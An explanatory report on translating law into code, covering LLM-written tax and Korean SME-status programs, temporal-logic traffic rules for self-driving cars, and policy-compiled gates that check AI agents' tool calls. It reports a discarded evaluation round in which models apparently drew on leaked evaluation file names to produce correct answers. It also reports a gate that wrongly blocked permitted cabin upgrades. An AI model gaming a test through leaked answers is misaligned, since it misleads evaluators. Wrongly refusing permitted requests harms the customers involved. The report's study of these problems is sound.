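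The other two silent errors were just as easy to miss. One rule sends people out of the room if they are blond or not wearing a tie. GPT-4's checking function for this rule returned "true" for everyone, and three of its four tests happened to expect "true". Another rule requires satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have counted a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero kilometres away.

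The experiment used only four sentences and one judge, so it cannot establish how often GPT-4 made such mistakes, and current models are much better. But it shows that running the code and reading it through is too weak a check, even when the reader wants the project to succeed.

### From valid code to correct tax returns

By 2025, models could write code in legal programming languages that few people know. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) built a benchmark for generating Catala from French tax law and concluded that automating the work looked feasible. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala 88.8% of the time in the 2025 study after seeing a few examples. Valid syntax means only that the code follows the language's grammar, which the secretary program also did.

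*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested whether the code reached the right answer. Models translated both American tax rules and the facts of a case into Prolog without worked examples. The smaller models solved only a few cases. All the larger ones solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better this way than with any other method in the study.

A high score can also come from an easier task. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) used models to turn data-breach laws from 13 American states into Python, and the results passed 89.4% of the tests. But the tests checked whether the model had labelled the parts of each rule as the researchers had. The code kept the conditions as quoted text, so it could not compute whether a company had to notify anyone.

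The largest improvement appeared in October 2026. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had models turn 26 American tax forms into programs, with a separate function for each line that needs a calculation. They ran each program on a set of practice returns. When a line came out wrong, the model rewrote that line's function. They then tested the finished program on 51 accountant-written returns that the model had never seen.

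The first draft of GPT-6's program got every line right on 95% of the 2025 returns, and repairs raised this to 100%. When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, without writing a program, it scored 38%, or 66% with web search. Repairs also raised GPT-5.5's score on the 2025 returns from 17.5% to 95%. On the 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 reached only 35.3%, mainly because its function for calculating refunds was faulty and caused an error in every return with a refund.

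Tax forms make the task easier, since the tax authority has already interpreted the law and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers. Even a perfect score leaves part of the program untested, because the accountants' returns covered only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take.

Han and colleagues therefore also tried mathematical proof. They took 50 random lines from the forms and used Claude Code to compare Claude Opus 5.5's function for each with a reference version. For 43 lines, it proved that the two functions give the same result for every possible input. For the other seven, it found inputs on which they differ. Opus had made a mistake in six of these, but in the seventh the error was in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

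### One firm and four layers of law

Bae chose a question that no form answers line by line: was a Korean company a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) on a particular date? SMEs get advantages in tax, finance and government contracts. The answer depends on four layers of law:

- The Framework Act on SMEs defines the status and lets a firm that outgrows it keep it for a three-year grace period.
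- A presidential decree sets the tests, which cover average revenue over three years, total assets and independence from other firms.
- An annex to the decree sets the revenue ceiling for each industry.
- Addenda at the end of each amending law or decree say how the change takes effect. They are as binding as the rest, but nobody merges them into the main text. The official consolidated version keeps them all at the end, including those that have expired.

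Haneul Gears, an invented company, was an SME in 2014 under the old tests of staff and capital. On 1 January 2015, the revenue test replaced them. If the ceiling for Haneul's industry is 100 billion won and its average revenue is 130 billion, a program that checks only the ceilings would classify it as no longer an SME.

But article 2(1) of the addenda to the 2014 amendment lets firms that were SMEs under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018. Haneul is therefore still an SME when it files its annual report in March 2017. Article 2(2) adds that firms that keep their status this way do not count as SMEs under the Act's grace period.

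That sentence has two possible meanings. It might only stop the two protections from running at the same time, in which case Haneul's three-year grace period begins when the addendum's protection ends. Or it might deny Haneul a grace period altogether. The choice determines Haneul's status for three years:

| Report for | Filed in | Ceilings only | Grace period follows | No grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
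| 2016 | March 2017 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| 2017 | March 2018 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| 2018 | March 2019 | Not an SME | SME | Not an SME |
| 2019 | March 2020 | Not an SME | SME | Not an SME |
| 2020 | March 2021 | Not an SME | SME | Not an SME |
| 2021 | March 2022 | Not an SME | Not an SME | Not an SME |

Bae adopted the reading with no grace period. The sentence refers to the firms themselves and lacks a phrase such as "while they are protected". Also, one stated aim of the amendment was to limit how many times a growing firm could keep its status. But the sentence still has a purpose if a grace period follows, because it stops that period from starting early. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on the point. A practising lawyer who reviewed the work preferred the reading with no grace period but recommended presenting both.

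### What the companies reported

Listed companies in Korea state in every annual report whether they are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for the years 2015 to 2023, wrote the rule for SME status by hand, and compared its results with the companies' statements.

Without the 2014 addendum, the rule agreed with 83–86% of the reports for 2015 to 2017. Adding the addendum and a limit of one grace period per firm raised this to 89–90%. Updating the ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years, only 3.5% of size decisions changed.

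Over all nine years, the full rule agreed with 89.1% of the reports, while a program that always answered "SME" would have agreed with 66%. Bae examined a sample of the disagreements, and many seemed to involve the independence test, which the rule omits, or grace periods that firms had used before the records began. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from missing facts rather than a misreading of the law.

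The two readings of article 2(2) give different answers for 189 of the reports, which come from 78 firms. In 130 of these reports, the company's statement fits the reading with no grace period. The wording of the reports also supports this reading. Six firms gave the date when their status ended, and all six dates fit it. Nine firms called themselves SMEs in all three disputed years, but eight had repeated their sentence from the 2017 report, when the addendum still protected them.

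A company that says it is not an SME gives up benefits, so its statement deserves some weight. But companies assess themselves and can repeat one another's mistakes. The result was also sensitive to data errors. An audit found that software had misread about 2% of the statements, and before Bae corrected them, the split was almost even, at 104 to 113. The records are useful evidence of how companies applied the provision, but a court could still decide that most of them were wrong.

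Bae had also used the reports to choose when an ordinary grace period begins, so checking that choice against them was not a fully independent test. To partly address this, Bae chose the starting date using half the firms and tested it on the other half, where it again worked better than the alternative.

### Four models and two answer keys

Bae next had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B write the SME rule in Python. In each run, the models received either no legal text, the current law, a short list of the main provisions for the right year, or a larger bundle that software had assembled by following cross-references. Unlike the short list, the bundle included addenda still in effect.

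Bae planned the main comparison, between the bundle and the short list, in advance. It consisted of 14 tests covering different years, groups of firms and answer keys. To win a test, the bundle had to do clearly better than the short list for at least three of the four models. It won no tests. It did clearly better for one or two models in eight tests and for none in the other six.

One reason is that Gemini often reached the right answer by applying the wrong rule. The facts about each firm included whether it had been an SME before 2015. Even when Gemini had not seen the addendum, it often used this fact to give the firm the Act's three-year grace period, which happened to produce the right status until the 2017 report. When Bae removed the fact from the input, the short-list programs' agreement with the hand-written rule fell from 85% to 48% for firms that the addendum covered.

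Opus rarely took this route, so it needed the addendum. For the same firms' 2015 reports, its programs matched the companies' statements 93.5% of the time with the bundle but only 34.8% with the short list.

The results also depended on the answer key. Gemini's programs written from the bundle agreed with Bae's hand-written rule in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%. The bundle's lead over the short list shrank from 2.1 percentage points against Bae's rule to 0.6 against the statements.

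Some shrinkage is inevitable. Let p be the share of reports that the hand-written rule gets right, 0.891. Each time the bundle leads a program to agree with that rule, the program gains a correct answer with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. If these changes were spread evenly over all the reports, the lead would be:

```
2.1 x (p - (1 - p))  =  2.1 x 0.782  =  1.6 points
```

The actual lead of 0.6 is much smaller. A larger share of the bundle's apparent advantage than expected came from cases where Bae's hand-written rule disagreed with the companies. In those cases, a model scored against Bae's rule earned credit for copying what may have been a mistake. This analysis was exploratory, and GPT-OSS did not show the same pattern, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the risk of rewarding copied mistakes is clear enough, and it applies to any benchmark whose author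 wrote both the rule and the expected answers.

The models also had to work without access to the answers. Bae discarded a first round because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, a model that had supposedly received no law gave the correct revenue ceiling every time. After it was isolated from the project's files, it gave the correct ceiling in 60% of cases.

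### American taxes and German hospitals

Bae repeated the exercise with 2,000 invented American tax returns for 2013 to 2022, using the TAXSIM calculator to get the correct answers. Because the amounts in the law change from year to year, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half the returns. The newest official document can also be the wrong one to use, because the tax authority publishes each year's amounts the previous autumn.

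Giving Gemini the right document hardly helped, however, because Gemini could already produce the amounts without it. Its programs matched TAXSIM to the dollar on 97.0% of returns with no legal text and on 97.3% with the statute and the right document. GPT-OSS could not produce the amounts on its own, and the document helped it more. Its programs came within 1% of TAXSIM on 31% of returns with the statute alone and on 57% with the document added.

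The TAXSIM calculator was sometimes less accurate than the model. On 52 high-income returns, Gemini's programs reduced a tax exemption in steps, as the statute requires, while TAXSIM reduced it smoothly. The difference changed the tax by $2 to $52. Independent records can therefore contain mistakes too, so it is worth investigating a disagreement before concluding that the program is wrong.

The German comparison used 7,845 decisions about whether hospitals could perform certain procedures. A hospital must expect to treat a minimum number of cases, and health insurers can challenge its forecast. A program that applied the thresholds and exceptions agreed with at most 90% of the decisions. Always approving would have matched 92%, because only 648 decisions were refusals, but it would have missed every refusal. The program identified about 85% of them.

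Better code would not close this gap, because the insurers can reject a forecast only if they have "justified substantial doubts", an open-textured standard. Among hospitals below the threshold with no exception, 34% still received permission for 2021. That share rose to 64% for 2022, when hospitals could cite the pandemic to support their forecasts.

### Checking rules without an answer key

Records like these are rare, so encoders also need tests that work without known answers. For example, a tester may not know how much tax two people should pay, but may still know that if they differ only in wages, the one with higher wages should not pay less. Programmers call checks like this metamorphic testing. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2026) describes a system in which some AI agents invent such comparisons while others write tax software.

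Such a test can still contain a misreading. One of Bae's tests required firms like Haneul to have lost their status by 2020, which is correct only if no grace period follows. A model that repaired its program to pass this test would have adopted the contested reading without anyone deciding it was right.

Another method is to compare several encodings of the same provision. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, each as a set of conditions leading to a yes or no. Another model matched the conditions with the same meaning. A solver then searched for the smallest sets of facts on which two encodings gave different answers.

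One example concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some systems that infer people's race from biometric data. The article has an exception that mentions law enforcement, and the models disagreed about its scope:

```
A   exempt if  law_enforcement
B   exempt if  law_enforcement and lawfully_acquired_data

They differ when:
    law_enforcement          =  true
    lawfully_acquired_data   =  false
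```

A language model turned the solver's result into a short story about a company selling such a system to the police. Four encodings prohibited the system and four allowed it. Legal commentators also disagree about how to read the exception, so the solver found a real ambiguity that a lawyer would need to resolve.

Other disagreements were plain mistakes. In a story about a gym contract, the manager makes up a clause during the sign-up meeting and later cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding also required the clause to have been drafted in advance, so it classified the clause as fair. Vernie and Grabmair concluded this was wrong because the gym's lack of proof should have been enough.

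This method compares what the programs do, which the Australian copyright study was criticised for not measuring. This matters because encodings with similar structures were hardly more likely to give the same answers. But the solver cannot find a mistake that both encodings share, and models trained on much of the same text may well share some. The method also depends on the language model having matched the conditions correctly, which Vernie and Grabmair could not fully verify.

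Heydari and Leowald propose a stricter arrangement, in which a language model writes rules in an extended version of Catala and a separate program checks them for contradictions, gaps and other formal faults. This can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the encoded rules, but not that those rules match the law. The model of Australia's credit law that accepted any licence could pass these checks because it was consistent.

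To find that kind of mistake, someone usually has to compare the encoding with the text. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tried this with Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out when organisations may lawfully process personal data. ChatGPT-5 drafted the rules in plain English and in Prolog, as a first step toward encoding them in PROLEG, a related language that Japanese researchers designed around exceptions and the burden of proof. Legal experts reviewed the English rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

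The lawyers found several small changes in ChatGPT's rules that altered the law's meaning. Under the GDPR, making a service conditional on consent to unnecessary data processing is one factor against that consent being valid. ChatGPT dropped the words "inter alia" ("among other things") and made this factor decisive. In another rule, it left out the requirement that steps taken before a contract must be at the person's own request. It also added a phrase about an "EU legal mandate" that does not appear in the article.

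Reviewers can also disagree with one another. The lawyers objected that ChatGPT had narrowed "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, since the term might also cover property. But ChatGPT's narrower version is at least defensible, because recital 46, in the GDPR's official introduction, describes an interest "essential for the life" of a person.

The study does not report how long the review took or how many mistakes the experts missed, so it is hard to know how much money a model saves by writing the first draft.

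## Traffic law for self-driving cars

Unlike a program that classifies a company or fills in a tax return, a self-driving car has to apply the law many times a second, and nobody reviews its decisions before it carries them out.

Traffic rules also depend heavily on time. Whether a car is following too closely can depend on what another car did two seconds ago. Researchers therefore often write these rules in temporal logic, which can express when, in what order and for how long something must hold. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has done much of this work, using German law.

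### From section 4(1) to a formula

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, tells drivers to keep far enough back, as a general rule, to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, encoded this and other motorway rules in four steps. They collected the legal sources, including court decisions and an international treaty, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language that a lawyer could check. Then they defined the terms and combined them into a formula. In simplified notation, the formula for section 4(1) is:

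```
ALWAYS (
      same_lane(ego, other)
  and in_front_of(ego, other)
  and not ONCE[0 to 3 s] ( cut_in(other, ego)
              and PREVIOUSLY not cut_in(other, ego) )
  =>  keeps_safe_distance(ego, other)
)
```

"Ego" is the self-driving car, and "other" is any vehicle within range of its sensors. Each of the four predicates is true or false at a given moment:

- `same_lane` is true if the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common. A vehicle straddling a line occupies two lanes.
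- `in_front_of` is true if the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of ego's front bumper.
- `cut_in` is true if the other vehicle straddles a line, is partly in ego's lane and is pointing towards it.
- `keeps_safe_distance` is true if the gap between the bumpers is longer than a calculated minimum.

ALWAYS means that the rule must hold at every moment of the drive. ONCE means that a condition held at some point in a past period, here the last three seconds, and PREVIOUSLY means that it held at the moment just before. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits such as "0 to 3 s" to the older linear temporal logic, which can put events in order but cannot measure durations.

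Suppose a van starts to cut in front of ego. `cut_in` is now true and was false just before, so the formula's condition for the start of a cut-in is met. For the next three seconds, ego has no duty to keep a safe distance from the van. After that the duty returns, and a gap that is still too short is a violation. Without the PREVIOUSLY condition, the three seconds would keep restarting for as long as the van stayed across the line.

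The exception applies only when another vehicle cuts in front of ego. If ego changes lanes and ends up too close behind a lorry, ego is in breach immediately, because the lorry did not cut in.

Section 4(1) doesn't mention cut-ins or a three-second limit. The exception is sensible, but the encoders chose the time limit, and it can produce odd results. If the van took five seconds to cross the line, ego's three seconds would run out while the van was still between lanes.

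### How far is safe?

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, separate two jobs that an encoder does. Codifying a rule gives it a logical form, and concretising it settles what its terms mean. Most of the difficulty in section 4(1) lies in concretising "safe distance". Maierhofer and colleagues calculate it like this:

```
safe distance  =  v_ego^2 / (2 x b_ego)
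                - v_other^2 / (2 x b_other)
                + v_ego x t
```

Here v is a vehicle's speed, b is its maximum braking deceleration and t is ego's reaction time. The first term is the distance ego needs to stop once it starts braking. The second is the distance the other vehicle covers while stopping, which gives ego extra room. The third is the distance ego travels before it reacts.

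In their evaluation, ego could brake at 10 m/s², the other vehicle could brake slightly harder, at 10.5 m/s², and ego reacted in 0.3 seconds. If ego is doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) behind a lorry doing 25 (90 km/h), the calculation is:

```
ego's braking distance      30^2 / 20    =  45.0 m
lorry's braking distance    25^2 / 21    =  29.8 m
ego's reaction distance     30 x 0.3     =   9.0 m

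safe distance   45.0 - 29.8 + 9.0        =  24.2 m
```

A gap of 25 metres is therefore lawful, and a gap of 20 metres is a violation. But a reaction time of one second would raise the minimum to 45.2 metres. If both vehicles could brake only half as hard, as on a wet road, the minimum would be 39.5 metres even with the fast reaction. The law specifies neither the reaction time nor the braking rates, so whoever sets them decides how close a car may drive.

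Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague partly because courts often decide cases with little evidence, whereas a self-driving car records what happened around it. Even when good records establish the distance between cars, someone still has to decide how quickly a car ought to react.

### Judging a recorded drive

The simplest use of such a formula is to check a drive after it has ended. Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all filmed for several seconds each by drones above German motorways.

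| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The rule begins with ALWAYS, so a vehicle failed if it came too close to another for even a moment. It also failed however small the violation was, as in the strictest speeding programs written at West Point. Nobody compared the results with the decisions of police or courts, so it is unknown how much of the failure rate came from bad driving and how much from strict settings. Every vehicle passed the rules on stopping, reversing and leaving room for emergency vehicles only because those situations never arose in the recordings.

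### Monitoring a car on the road

A monitor can also run while the car is driving. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2024) presents one for Chinese law. Each rule has a trigger and a test. For example, if the car is travelling below 100 km/h on a motorway with a vehicle ahead, the monitor tests whether the gap is more than 50 metres. The triggers save time because the monitor can skip rules that do not apply.

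The 50-metre figure comes from the law, but Article 44 requires only that a driver changing lanes not impede other vehicles. Yu and colleagues used recordings of real traffic to turn this requirement into a minimum gap. They counted a lane change as interference if the driver behind braked noticeably or swerved, then looked for the gap that best separated these cases from the rest. Under the resulting rule, a car that changes lanes while travelling 5 metres per second slower than the car behind needs a gap of 30.6 metres.

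This threshold wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed eight violations. That is a lot of false alarms for a monitor meant to support government enforcement, and Yu and colleagues wrote that such a monitor should avoid them. Their threshold for left turns across oncoming traffic raised only nine false alarms but missed 42 violations.

Basing thresholds on what most drivers do makes the results easier for them to accept, but it also turns common habits, including bad ones, into the legal standard. For example, the law prohibits driving on a lane line, but the monitor allows it for up to six seconds because 99% of recorded lane changes took no longer than that.

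Yu and colleagues then ran the monitor on recordings from four congested Chinese motorways. It flagged 95% of the vehicles it checked for speed as breaking the speed rules, and 84% of those it checked for distance as following too closely. Most were in slow traffic. One car was doing 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 100 km/h, a technical violation that the driver could not easily have avoided. In a road test with a self-driving commercial vehicle, the monitor detected all three violations that the team staged. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle to using the monitor.

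This monitor reports a violation only once it has begun, which can be too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Every position is lawful until the car reaches the sign, but by then it cannot get back into the right-hand lane. A planner that plans only two seconds ahead will not detect the problem in time.

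Their system learns to predict violations further ahead. It uses signal temporal logic, which can score how well a car complies, not just whether it does. With the simplest score, a car 30 metres behind the lorry in the earlier example would get +5.8, because it has 5.8 metres to spare, and a car 20 metres behind would get −4.2. The system learns which situations tend to lead to low scores later, and the planner avoids them. In tests on recorded German motorway traffic, the system predicted and prevented violations beyond the planner's own horizon.

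### Planning only lawful manoeuvres

Encoded rules can also limit which manoeuvres a car can choose. In *SanDRA* (2025), Lin, Illing and Althoff had a language model suggest manoeuvres and a separate program reject the unlawful ones. The model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads a description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, such as "slow down and stay in lane".

The program writes each manoeuvre as a temporal-logic formula and combines it with three German traffic rules, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed. It then works out every position and speed the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding collisions. If at some point no such position and speed remain, the car cannot perform the manoeuvre lawfully, and the program tries the next one. If all three manoeuvres fail, the car carries out an emergency plan prepared in advance.

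In one test, a simulated car approached a German traffic light at 28 km/h with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, and its second was to move there at a steady speed. Both would have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in its current lane, was safe but became impossible once the program added the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking hard, which the rule on unnecessary braking prohibited. The car therefore used its emergency plan and stopped.

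Both rules come from section 4(1), and whether they conflict depends partly on how they are encoded. Maierhofer and colleagues allow hard braking when the gap is already too short, whereas Lin and colleagues allow it only in the emergency plan, never in an ordinary manoeuvre.

Lin and colleagues also ran the system on a simulated motorway, 30 times in each of three traffic settings. The table compares versions with and without the traffic rules, with ranges covering the three settings. Both versions allowed for everything other drivers might lawfully do, and neither had a collision.

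| Result | Without traffic rules | With traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a safe distance, out of 30 | 19.6–25.0 | 27.6–28.4 |
| Steps obeying all three rules, out of 30 | 13.1–16.5 | 20.2–20.9 |
| Share of steps using the emergency action | 4–8% | 26–27% |
| Distance travelled | 86–114 m | 70–86 m |

The rules made the car more lawful but slower, and it still broke at least one rule in about a third of the steps. This was partly because most runs began with the car too close to another vehicle, so it had to start with emergency braking.

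Including the rules in GPT-4o's instructions had little effect, so the researchers left the job of checking manoeuvres to the separate program. That program took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, which is far too slow for driving. A small model that the researchers trained for the task took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was still faster than asking either model, so the language model was needed only to choose among the lawful ones.

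Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues write in *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025) that engineers can fully control whether a vehicle obeys traffic rules unless other road users break them. This is true only of the rules as encoded, and only if the car perceives the road correctly. Manas, Keser and Knoll warn in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) that small changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The car would then follow a speed limit where it should stop.

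### When every option breaks a rule

An emergency stop is not always a good answer. If a broken-down car blocks the lane and the only way past is to cross the lane marking, a planner that treats every rule as absolute would wait behind it indefinitely.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank the rules and choose the manoeuvre that violates them least, starting with the most important. The method works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Here is an invented version of the breakdown, with violations scored from 0 (none) to 9:

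```
                    no         return    make       stay      combined
                    collision  to lane   progress   in lane   score
wait behind it         0          0         9          0        0090
pass and return        0          0         1          4        0014
pass and stay out      0          5         0          9        0509
scrape past it         7          0         0          0        7000
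```

The car chooses the option with the lowest combined score, so it passes and returns to its lane. The usual way to apply such a ranking is to solve a separate problem for each rule in turn, which takes longer as rules are added. Halder and colleagues make the calculation manageable in roughly the same way as the example above, by combining the scores into one number. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels, with the most important rule first, so that standard software can minimise the result. However, two violations of slightly different size may round to the same level, and the choice between them then depends on a less important rule.

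The ranking determines the result. If "stay in lane" came before "make progress", waiting would score 0009 and passing 0041, so the car would wait. Huang and colleagues also rank their rules, putting safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the ban on driving faster than traffic to the left third. These choices are reasonable, but they were made by engineers rather than legislators.

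German law is more cautious about letting a car choose which rule to break. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, an autonomous vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a minimal-risk state, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. Halder's planner could supply that proposal.

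The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. This standard allows for an occasional violation, unlike a formula that begins with ALWAYS. Neither Act supplies a formula for safe distance, so satisfying the Munich version would not by itself prove that a car had driven lawfully. Yu and colleagues want government agencies to help set such thresholds. According to Manas and colleagues, the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021.

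The choice of thresholds and rankings matters more because responsibility is moving away from the person in the car. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) quote the 2022 update to the UK's Highway Code, under which people are not responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives while it is validly driving itself. They argue that at the highest levels of automation, liability falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers.

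### Prakken's list of difficulties

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Henry Prakken used Dutch traffic law as a case study to examine five long-standing difficulties in encoding law: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and the need for common sense.

Later work handles exceptions well when the encoder can foresee them, as with the car that cuts in. But Halder and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to list every combination of circumstances in which rules might conflict. Ranking rules by importance resolves conflicts that nobody listed, provided that the same ranking suits every situation. Changes in the law are easier to manage, because an encoder can often revise one predicate or threshold without changing the other rules.

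Researchers can now set thresholds for vague legal terms by calculating them from physics, as in the safe-distance formula, or by deriving them from drivers' behaviour. The two methods can disagree. Yu and colleagues examined 767 lane changes and found that most left the car behind less room than a physical safety model requires, but only 33 clearly disturbed the driver behind. A monitor based on the physical model would therefore have flagged most of these lane changes as violations, including many that a monitor based on behaviour would have allowed.

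Rules that require common sense remain the hardest to encode. Under Rule 171 of the Highway Code, drivers must stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The first part has the force of statute and is easy to encode, but the second requires judgment, as do the many instructions to "take extra care".

A good driver sometimes breaks a rule on purpose, for example by edging past a red light to let an ambulance through. Sartor and colleagues deal with this by separating the detection of a violation from the decision to punish it. They wrote the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, converted them to Prolog and used them in a simulation with three roads and two junctions. Monitoring software logs possible violations, and separate "validators" use the vehicle's own record of its reasoning to check whether an exception applies.

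This is close to how the law treats human drivers, who can explain themselves afterwards. It helps less with deciding whether to cross a red light for an ambulance. A human driver can take the risk and hope that a court will understand, but a manufacturer has to decide beforehand whether all its cars may cross and what evidence of an ambulance they need.

### Translating traffic rules with language models

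Experts wrote the Munich formulas by hand. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, later extended the work from motorways to junctions. Formalizing a whole traffic code by hand would take much longer. *TR2MTL* (2024), by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, was an early attempt to use language models for the task. The system prompted a model to reason step by step and translate each rule into metric temporal logic, and a person then checked the result.

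In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the human step. Their instructions make the model identify who must do what and under which conditions, then describe the road scene that the rule assumes, before mapping the rule to logic and writing the Prolog code. For a ban on overtaking across a solid white line, the model has to state that the line separates two directions of traffic and that overtaking would mean entering the oncoming lane. Human readers already know this, so the rule leaves it out, but it has to be written into the Prolog program.

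With the four-stage method, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 15 of 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. It got 12 right when it worked directly from ordinary English with 19 examples, and 11 when it worked from a loose form of Logical English. A difference of three or four rules out of 20 could easily be chance, and the four-stage method got one rule wrong that both simpler methods got right. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect than to how often they happen now.

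One rule forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. All three methods failed to capture the link between the narrow lane and the ban. Other weaknesses came from the target language. Prolog has no built-in way to express time, so the model tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions. The model also handled many exceptions written with "unless" but did not consistently record which rule prevails when two conflict.

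A better model might avoid these mistakes and still leave out what the car needs most, which is a specific number. When a rule required a safe distance, the model often wrote only `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)`. That is a faithful translation, because the law gives no number either. But a car behind a lorry at 108 km/h needs a set distance to keep, whether 24 metres or 45, and somebody with the authority to decide has to set it.

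## Company policies compiled into checks on AI agents

Runtime checks are easier to try on an airline's rules for its customer-service agent than on traffic law, because the airline can decide when its customers may cancel a booking, while a car maker cannot decide what the law means by a safe distance. Engineers often use "gate" to mean a program that tests each tool call, such as a request to cancel a reservation, before it takes effect.

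Without a gate, the company puts its policy into the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. Researchers study how well this works on tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model plays customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy document contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so the system will carry out a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

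### From a policy document to a gate

In October 2026, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, presented a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the document into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. EXTRACT has a language model restate each clause as "block these tools when this condition holds". The model must choose the condition from a fixed list that people wrote beforehand, with 34 conditions for the three businesses in tau2-bench. The compiler runs this pass five times because the model's answers vary.
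3. RESOLVE compares each candidate rule with the descriptions of the tools and repairs or rejects any rule that could not work. The compiler then keeps the rules that most of the five runs agree on.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only EXTRACT uses a language model. Once the rules exist, the gate decides each call in a few microseconds without consulting one.

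A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a tool while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks the tool until its condition is true. If the gate lacks a fact it needs to check the condition, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about consent and authorisation.

The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler turns it into this rule, shown here in simplified notation:

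```
rule        AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type        prohibition
tool        update_reservation_flights
condition   cabin_is_basic_economy
source      "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

RESOLVE confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the gate needs to look up the cabin.

Suppose Maria has a basic economy ticket for Thursday and asks to fly on Friday instead. The agent looks up her reservation, and the gate stores the cabin class from the result. When the agent calls `update_reservation_flights` with the Friday flight, the rule's condition is true, so the gate blocks the call before it reaches the booking system and returns an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence. The agent can then explain the refusal to Maria.

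If Maria wants to keep her flights and pay for a better cabin, another clause allows it, even for basic economy. But the agent has to use the same tool, so the gate blocks this call too. The rule is a silent error of a kind that language models also make with statutes. In a sample of refusals that Yu and colleagues audited, all 15 from this rule were attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of those refusals were wrong, and a language model acting as judge found other faults in the remaining 11 calls. The team's hand-written comparison rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have exposed it.

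### Where the facts come from

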